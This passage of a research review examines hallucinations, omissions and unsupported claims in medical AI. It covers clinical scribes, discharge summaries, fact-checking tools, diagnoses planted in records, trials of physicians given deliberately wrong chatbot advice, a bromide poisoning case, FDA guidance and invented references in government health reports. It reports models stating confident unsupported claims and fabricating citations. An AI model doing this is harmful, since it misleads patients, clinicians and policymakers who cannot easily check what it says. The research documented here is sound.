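Grolleau and colleagues tested a system that summarises a hospital stay from the notes written during it. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the ten-week pilot, in which 11 physicians on one Stanford ward used the system, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, reports that two summaries had hallucinations, 25 had omissions and one could have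 caused moderate harm.

In the Gold Coast trial, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking habits. This figure can't be used to work out what share of notes contained hallucinations. The trial's 100 clinicians used the scribe for 7,499 consultations, about 75 each. If only 0.8% of notes had contained a noticeable hallucination, scattered at random, 47% of clinicians with 75 notes each would have seen at least one. The true rate could be far higher, since a fifth of those who reported hallucinations called them frequent.

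| Study | Source text | Who looked for errors | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcripts of mock consultations | Two doctors, with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real consultations | The patient's own physician, usually hours later | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Notes from a hospital stay | Physicians on the ward | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries |
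| Memon and colleagues | Real consultations | Staff answering a survey | Seen by 47% of respondents | Not counted |
| Ontario audit | Two simulated consultations | Staff of the province's health agency and ministry | 45% of vendors | 30% of vendors |

Differences in units alone can produce gaps of this size, so these rates don't show that Grolleau's summariser is safer than the Davis scribe, or that either is worse than GPT-4 with a good prompt. Hudon also lists a separate study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% of clinical summaries. That study used nearly the same version of GPT-4 as Asgari and colleagues, and its result is close to the 45% chance of at least one hallucination that their sentence rate implies for a 40-sentence note.

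The definitions differ too. The Davis survey defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. A true but undiscussed detail would therefore not count, but it would under the definition Asgari and colleagues used. When the scribe misstated something that people had discussed, the Davis physicians recorded an "accidental inclusion", which they found in another 9.3% of notes. Grolleau and colleagues also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, and found inaccuracies in 20 of the 100 summaries.

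Evaluations agree even less on what counts as an omission. The Davis physicians counted anything they would have included themselves. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 drafts, but when six physicians each wrote those six notes by hand, they left out the item missing from the model's draft in 21 of the 36 cases. Other evaluations don't count errors. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study of 292 pairs of summaries, used five-point scales and found the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

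The checkers also had different evidence. Asgari's doctors had the transcript open, whereas the Davis physicians had only the finished draft and their memory of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours later, so they could easily have missed a plausible invention. The Davis physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer notes than the organisers had asked for.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a model for the same 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The model's narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82, according to Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *CuraView*. Most of the difference came from omissions, which Hudon puts at 1.75 per narrative for the model and 0.86 for the physicians. The physicians had slightly more hallucinations, 0.31 per narrative against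 0.23. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true, because a physician can write down something learned at the bedside that no earlier note contains.

### Checking a draft against the record

When a summary is drawn from a long record, most of the effort of checking it goes into finding the relevant passage. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that listed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record. A busy reader would have had to search the record to find the correct word.

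Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the search. Their system splits a text into statements, as in the general procedure for scoring claims, and splits the patient's whole record into facts. For each statement it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, and a language model chooses one of three labels:

- **Supported:** the record fully confirms the statement.
- **Not Supported:** the record contradicts the statement or confirms only part of it.
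- **Not Addressed:** the record does not mention it.

"Not Supported" therefore covers both contradicted claims and some that merely lack full support. A "Not Addressed" statement may be an invention or new information that the clinician wants to add, and a clinician would handle the two labels differently. The system's own example shows how easily they are confused. In a summary for a man with an infected bile duct, it labelled 27 statements Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. One of the Not Supported statements was that he was put on a breathing tube because of septic shock, but the nurses had recorded that it was for a procedure. The other was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The stated reason for that label was that the retrieved facts did not mention the condition, which sounds more like Not Addressed.

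To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Half the summaries were the hospital's originals, and a model wrote the other half from the same patients' notes. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement.

Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. They infer that it checks facts better than the average clinician. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second for single claims:

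| Model-written summaries | VeriFact with the consensus | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

There was no real difference on single claims. The comparison also favours the software, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes. A typical clinician would probably agree with the consensus more often than with another clinician.

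Most of the agreement came from supported statements. Among single claims that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. This figure is low partly because the group includes every claim on which one clinician dissented, but agreement beyond chance was also close to zero (0.09). VeriFact was similarly weak at distinguishing the two negative labels, which separate false statements from those absent from the record, but it was much more reliable at confirming that a statement is in the record.

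VeriFact did worse on the physicians' own summaries, where agreement on single claims was 79.2% even with the negative labels merged. The physicians had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that were missing from the dataset, so many of their statements had no match in the record. A hospital that used VeriFact on doctor-edited drafts would probably see more of these mismatches. The system also can't detect omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true.

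### Inference and invention

A clinical note is partly an interpretation, so it is hard to decide which of its claims are "supported". *Beyond Literal Summarization* used a strict judge and a lenient one, and the strict judge counted about four times as many hallucinations. The paper argues that the strict standard mistakes medical reasoning for error. Some of the strict judge's objections were plainly wrong, such as rejecting "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril.

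The argument applies to vocabulary and also to inferred diagnoses, such as the peptic ulcer mentioned earlier. In the sample consultation, the doctor stops the patient's daily ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. Any doctor reading the transcript would guess that the doctor suspected an ulcer, and the model includes that diagnosis in its note. According to this argument, if developers penalised such inferences, models would learn to write notes that were faithful to the transcript but missed the clinical point.

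The objection remains that a reader can't tell an inference from an observation, and it applies to more than the diagnosis. The same note lists "alert, in no acute distress" under examination findings. The lenient judge accepted this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript mentions vital signs. The note also records "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung cancer screening.

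The note also suggests a referral to a gastroenterologist if the symptoms persist, although the doctor had not mentioned one. The lenient standard accepts this suggestion as normal care, but it could fail the evaluation by Ontario's auditor, who counted unmentioned referrals and blood tests as fabrications.

A summary can also include a reasonable inference that is false. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives the example of a summary that described a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". Poor control is the usual reason for a higher dose, but according to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Asgari and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of error by instructing the model not to link causes to conditions unless the physician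 had done so.

Both sides have a point, and a separate label for inferences would address most of their concerns. Ye and colleagues grade a statement as weakly supported if the evidence is indirect, as when a record lists long-term metformin but no diagnosis of diabetes. Hudon cites similar professional guidance for human authors in forensic psychiatry, under which an expert's report must separate facts from inferences and verified from unverified information. A scribe could write "possible peptic ulcer (inferred; not stated by the doctor)", which the doctor could confirm or delete. The lenient standard counts the diagnosis as supported, which leaves no reason to ask the doctor about it.

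### Errors that later models inherit

A signed note becomes a source for the next summary. In November 2026, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested what happens when models read records that other models have partly written. The researchers altered the records of 300 hospital admissions from before such tools existed and had seven open-weight models summarise each stay.

In the first experiment, the researchers added model-written summaries of the earlier notes to the record or, for comparison, the same amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate. When the insertions made up half the record, the main model's summaries were rated 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale with model-written insertions than with copied human text. The effect is modest, about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs, but textual similarity to the physician's own summary fell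 for all seven models. Copied human notes that a model had only reworded had no such effect, so the damage came from the content of the model-written summaries, not their style.

The second experiment concerned unsupported diagnoses. A real note might mention that a cancer's return is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it, and a model could take this to mean that the doctor is considering a recurrence. To imitate such errors, the researchers had a model reword a passage in each record and then add a diagnosis that was not in the record, phrased as an unconfirmed possibility. They counted the diagnosis as passed on only if it appeared in the summary of the record with the added diagnosis and not in the summary of the record that was only reworded.

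The main model's summaries included 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The models almost always kept these diagnoses as possibilities, and presented them as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard summary quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice the added diagnoses.

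A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample was very small, the errors were artificial and the experiment covered only one round of copying. But it does show how an unsupported claim can later pass a check against the record. Once "possible pulmonary embolism" is in a signed note, a system like VeriFact can find it there and label the next summary's mention of it Supported.

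### Summaries of clinical trials

Published trial results are a better source to check a summary against than a consultation, because they are public and permanent. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, selected 200 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, most of them in cancer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for clinicians, patients and the insurers who decide what to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The prompts told the models to use only the trial's registry entry and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling gaps.

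Unsupported claims were still the main failure. One annotator scored 51 items on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 means fully faithful and 1 means a clear violation:

| Aspect | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.29 |
| Selective reporting | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 |

An average of 1.55 is possible only if at least 23 of the 51 items got the lowest score. A typical violation might be an explanation of how a drug works, which the registry entry does not contain. The explanation could well be true (the study did not assess this), but it would still mislead a reader who took it for a trial finding. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse, perhaps because plain language requires more rephrasing.

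The finding is based on those 51 items and one person's judgement. For the full 1,800, Williams used a small model that estimates whether each sentence follows from the registry entry. Its scores barely correlated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, but even 0.22 would make the model a poor detector of unsupported claims.

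Williams then gave the models ten related research abstracts per trial as background. The automatic score rose by a tiny amount, 0.0125 on a scale of 0 to 1, which was statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs to compare. The score doesn't track unsupported claims, so it can't show whether the abstracts reduced them. The abstracts also gave the models more outside material to add.

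## Harm to patients and the limits of human review

An unsupported claim in a medical answer injures a patient only if someone acts on it and the action causes harm. Many studies measure how often answers contain potentially harmful content. Fewer test whether readers notice it, and the evidence on actual injuries consists mostly of individual cases. One of these measures can't substitute for another, because a dangerous answer does no harm if a pharmacist catches it.

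### How often answers could do harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who built SourceCheckup.) For each case, language models proposed actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, and three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action that scored 3 or less is an error of commission, and leaving out one that scored 7 or more is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme score.

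In the mid-2026 version of the study, the team tested 20 recent language models and four medical products that use retrieval. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the four medical products had the lowest rates.

Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and removing unsupported claims would not fix these.

Errors of commission were rarer but could be serious. One question concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended a cautious repeat infusion with extra medication.

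Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages describe these cases and are not rates of injury. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78), but it often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. The tests took place in May and June 2026, so the results don't cover newer models.

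Public chatbots did worse in an audit that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026, though the test was designed to be harder. In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each. Two experts in each subject judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

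"Problematic" is a broader category than "false". eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* notes that some of the answers hedged in a way that gave a false balance between scientific and unscientific views, which an answer can do without making any contradicted claim.

The researchers also chose prompts to push the chatbots toward misinformation or inadvisable treatment, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). Ordinary users don't usually do this, so the audit probably overstates how often they get bad answers. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The versions tested are now well out of date.

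The rate was lower for questions from patients. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 such questions were unsafe, depending on the model. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

### Whether lay readers notice

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had the now-obsolete GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated each GPT-3 answer, and the researchers classed an answer as inaccurate if most of its ratings were "maybe" or "no". They then showed 96 people ten answers each, drawn from the doctors' answers, GPT-3's accurate answers and its inaccurate ones, without naming the source.

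| Readers' judgement | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted 87% of the inaccurate answers. The physicians had doubted some of these answers without judging them false, so this figure is not the rate at which people believe outright falsehoods. The readers were also imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully.

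*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, using answers that were plainly right or wrong. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day. The wrong one gave 500 mg and allowed up to 7,400 mg a day, about three times the correct maximum.

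Across the three topics, readers rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.63. This means a person who saw a correct answer would rate it higher than a person who saw a wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pooled figures may hide differences between topics. Readers rated medical answers lower than the others on average, but being more suspicious of all medical answers doesn't help a reader tell whether the right dose is 100 mg or 500 mg. Trust in the wrong answers fell sharply when the researchers revealed which ones they were, so readers evidently cared about accuracy but had been unable to judge it.

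*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, suggests that people without medical training have few independent grounds for checking an AI's recommendation because they can't weigh one diagnosis against another.

Even readers who notice errors may not become more cautious. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed general factual questions with an assistant that was either helpful or misleading. Those who got no feedback on the facts were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones. Yet among them, those given the misleading assistant trusted it as much as others trusted the helpful one. If the same is true in medicine, a patient who rejects one odd statement from a chatbot may still believe the next. Feedback on medical advice often comes late, and a patient whose back pain goes away will not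 learn whether the advice was sound.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion from an automated system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

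| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

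The trial was small, and GPT-4o is an old model, though the model's age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not whether it is worse than no advice.

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Passerini and colleagues point out that professionals tend to be overconfident and may dismiss correct information that conflicts with their beliefs. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a randomised study of 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they could consult GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything.

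Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans, but still scored lower than leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all its recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above that of GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed useful ideas that the model lacked.

That calculation is not a reason for doctors to accept everything a model recommends. Accepting everything worked there because GPT-5.4's advice on these cases was mostly good, but in the Pakistani trial it would have meant adopting three planted errors. Reviewers need to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and the two studies suggest that physicians do both imperfectly.

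### Why unverifiable claims are harder to review

Physicians could detect the planted errors in the trial by comparing the advice with the written case, a reference book or their training. They can't check an unverifiable claim this way. If a chatbot tells a doctor that the patient on apixaban described earlier has a healthy stomach lining, and the record doesn't mention the stomach, the doctor can only delete the claim, arrange an examination or let it stand. Letting it stand takes no effort, and nothing on the page will look wrong.

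Checking also uses the time the tool was supposed to save. At the pace clinicians checked summaries in the VeriFact study, the eight claims in the apixaban answer would take about 20 minutes to check. The physicians in the automation bias trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each whole case.

Unverifiable claims may take the longest to check, because a reviewer can keep searching for evidence that doesn't exist until they give up. A reviewer short of time will do better to look up a drug interaction, which takes a minute, and skip a claim that might take an hour. As a result, the claims with the least support may get the least scrutiny. None of these experiments planted claims that nobody could check, so the size of the problem is unknown.

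Shared responsibility can make this worse. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although models can't reliably signal the limits of their knowledge. They also note that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. A reviewer who checks each sentence will not find what is missing without working through the case independently, and then the draft saves very little work.

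### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

Chatbots could help by warning users about weak answers, but most public ones rarely do. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit gave consistently confident answers with few disclaimers, and declined only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with one fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025.

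The loss of general disclaimers may matter less than it appears from the figures, because they don't identify which claims to doubt. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the right and wrong labetalol answers both ended with the same advice to consult a health professional. A reader who followed that advice would have been safe in either case, but couldn't have learned from it that one of the doses was five times too high.

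A confidence rating is more specific, if readers understand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted such ratings differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer and she didn't need to, so a guess with a high rating would have gone unchecked.

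In the large experiment, different indicators had only small effects on average accuracy ratings, which ranged from 3.66 for answers with a confidence rating in a speech bubble to 3.79 for answers with source icons. No difference between indicators was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by the same team, 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Such surveys may overstate how much people check, since nobody observes them doing it.

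A warning attached to a particular answer may work better for physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and for three of the cases the advice contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues:

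- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations
- an accuracy score for the advice on that case, with a green, amber or red light, based on the average rating from three models of different families

The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue helped, and the interval is wide enough that the benefit may be very small. The method also depends on the three models detecting the error. They might detect one that conflicts with the written case or with standard medicine, but they have no more information than ChatGPT about a finding that nobody recorded. A green light on an unverifiable claim could make a doctor trust it more.

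### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known published case of injury after a chatbot consultation. A 60-year-old man came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to leave, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

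The man later said he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, instead of table salt (sodium chloride). His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He improved with treatment and went home after three weeks.

The blood test and his recovery make the diagnosis of bromide poisoning secure. The role of ChatGPT is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They don't know what he asked, whether he mentioned food or whether the answer included a warning. They judged from the dates that he probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

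The doctors asked GPT-3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The response contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, though the answer he got may have been different.

ChatGPT may have told him nothing false. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and a chemist could confirm that from a textbook. The danger came from applying the statement to food. If so, a claim-by-claim check would have marked the answer as supported, and its fault would have been an omission, the most common kind in the NOHARM results.

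One case can show that such an injury is possible, but not how common it is. Counting injuries would require doctors to ask patients about chatbots, patients to remember and keep their conversations, and someone to judge whether the patient would have done the same thing after an ordinary web search. Most of the clinicians surveyed by Kim, Jeong and colleagues thought hallucinations could harm patients, but their opinions don't show how often this happens. Patients who went to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice are just as hard to count.

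### Weighing harm against access

The harm that models might do has to be compared with what would happen without them. Wu and colleagues found that recommending nothing in each of their 100 cases had the potential for severe harm in 37% of them. The rate was lower for every model they tested, with a maximum of 24.6%.

Doing nothing is a weak standard for comparison, because a patient without a chatbot can often still see a doctor. The randomised study made a more realistic comparison and also favoured AI, finding that physicians wrote better plans with it than with conventional resources alone. The questions were difficult enough that the original doctors had asked a specialist, so the improvement could matter a great deal where patients wait months for one. However, the study scored only written plans and did not follow patients to see whether they fared better.

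These findings don't carry over to patients who use a chatbot alone, because the physicians could recognise some bad advice and knew which details to include in a question. Patients may still gain from explanations they can follow. Readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated their understanding of accurate AI answers at 4.58 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers. But they rated their understanding of inaccurate AI answers at 4.48, so clear explanations can also make bad information easy to absorb.

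The balance of benefit and harm depends on what the patient asks and what they would otherwise do. A question about what an NSAID is carries little risk, but one about whether to stop apixaban before an operation carries more.

### The US rule on independent review

US law already attaches consequences to whether a clinician can check what software recommends. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which takes it outside the FDA's oversight of devices. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software qualifies for the exclusion only if it meets four criteria:

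1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

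The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the sources behind the software's recommendations and making them available to the user. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways.

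The FDA also considers whether the professional has time to carry out a review. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because automation bias increases when there is little time to consider other information. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

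Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, by contrast, meets the definition of a device even if it shows all its sources, though under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software. The definition also depends on the intended purpose, so the maker of a general chatbot may argue that it is not a medical product. Covington points out that the guidance still focuses on tools for professionals, so this rule gives the patient on apixaban little protection.

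The FDA's guidance on tools for professionals favours claims that a reader can trace. One of its examples of software outside the device definition is a program that warns of drug interactions based on current labels, and the FDA advises linking such warnings directly to the source. Software remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. The guidance doesn't ban unsupported claims, but a developer whose product makes them may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

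The guidance also recommends that the software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data. Under this recommendation, the apixaban answer would inform the doctor that the record contains nothing about the patient's stomach lining, instead of calling the lining healthy.

A tool could follow these recommendations and still mislead. Under the guidance, developers should identify sources, but they don't have to show that each source supports the sentence that cites it, and real sources often don't. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what a busy clinician does with it. In the automation bias trial, ChatGPT's errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had training, conventional references and the freedom to ignore it.

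## Unsupported evidence in health policy and the research it rests on

A wrong answer from a chatbot mainly affects the person who asked and anyone in their care. If a health department builds the same answer into a staffing plan or a funding rule, the error affects everyone the plan or rule covers, most of whom will never read the document. Reference lists also give policy documents the authority of published research, even though readers probably open few of the sources. A doctor can check a model's advice against the patient in the room, but the people who apply a policy often have only the document and its references.

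### How an invented reference travels

An invented reference can get from a model's draft into law and research in four steps:

1. An official or consultant asks a model for research to support a claim. The model supplies a reference with a plausible title and the names of real researchers.
2. The reference goes into a report under the name of a department or consulting firm.
3. The reference, or the claim it was meant to support, appears in a rule that others must follow.
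4. Researchers copy the reference into their own papers without opening it, and search engines then list it because papers cite it.

The cases below document these steps separately, and none of them follows a single reference all the way.

The fourth step makes later checks less reliable. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for cited works that don't seem to exist. Their checking software accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, because real works missing from the main databases also appear this way. The software would therefore accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

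A reference that names a well-known researcher may also be invented. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the authors named in suspected fake references to real researchers, who had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable real references. An expert who recognises a leading name may be less inclined to look the paper up.

### Two government reports from 2025

In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, led by the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. It cited over 500 studies, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that some of these studies did not exist, and it eventually counted at least seven. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, but she said that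 neither she nor her colleagues had written it.

Only seven of the 500 references were invented, so a quick check would probably have missed them. A reader who looked up ten at random would have had a 13% chance of finding at least one, and would have needed to look up 47 for a 50% chance.

Other references were real but did not support the claims. The report cited a study by Mariana Figueiro as evidence about screen time and children's sleep. Figueiro told NOTUS that the participants were college students and that the report named the wrong journal, according to Fortune (2025). Another researcher said her team's review compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo, and did not include psychotherapy.

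Kennard and Manto (2025) reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI. A health department spokesperson said the media should focus on what matters, according to Deseret News (2025). Formatting could explain a wrong journal name, but not a citation to a paper that its supposed author never wrote.

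Within hours the White House published a new version with all seven references replaced. Two replacements were real studies by the authors originally cited, and five were completely different works. It was unclear whether the new sources supported the report's claims, according to Environmental Health News' *White House quietly updates MAHA report that included non-existent study citations*. If the claims stayed the same, someone chose the new sources to fit conclusions the commission had already published.

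The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan meant to guide ten years of hiring. In November 2025 the news site The Independent reported that at least four of the plan's cited sources did not exist or appeared not to (*PCs to review A.I. use in government-commissioned reports*). One was an article titled "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", according to CTV News. A study on that subject would help a province decide whether to recruit at home or abroad.

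Deloitte told Fortune that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively" used it to support a small number of research citations. It promised corrections but stood by its recommendations, saying the errors did not affect the findings (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Yet the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from the invented papers, according to Paoli's account of the investigation. Both statements can be true only if other evidence supports the same conclusions, and readers need to know what that evidence is.

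The province asked Deloitte to review the whole plan, and the premier asked a minister to work out guidelines for consultants' use of AI. Deloitte Australia had already given the Australian government a partial refund for a welfare report with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a World Bank paper on obesity with at least 14 fake references.

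### Hennepin County v. HHS

In 2026 a US court considered apparently invented references in a document with legal force. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds local projects. Congress requires three-quarters of the project money to go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

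On 23 June 2026 HHS invited applications under new conditions. Projects had to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", defined by HHS as understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all existing grants. Two counties, including Hennepin County in Minnesota, sued together with a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organisation.

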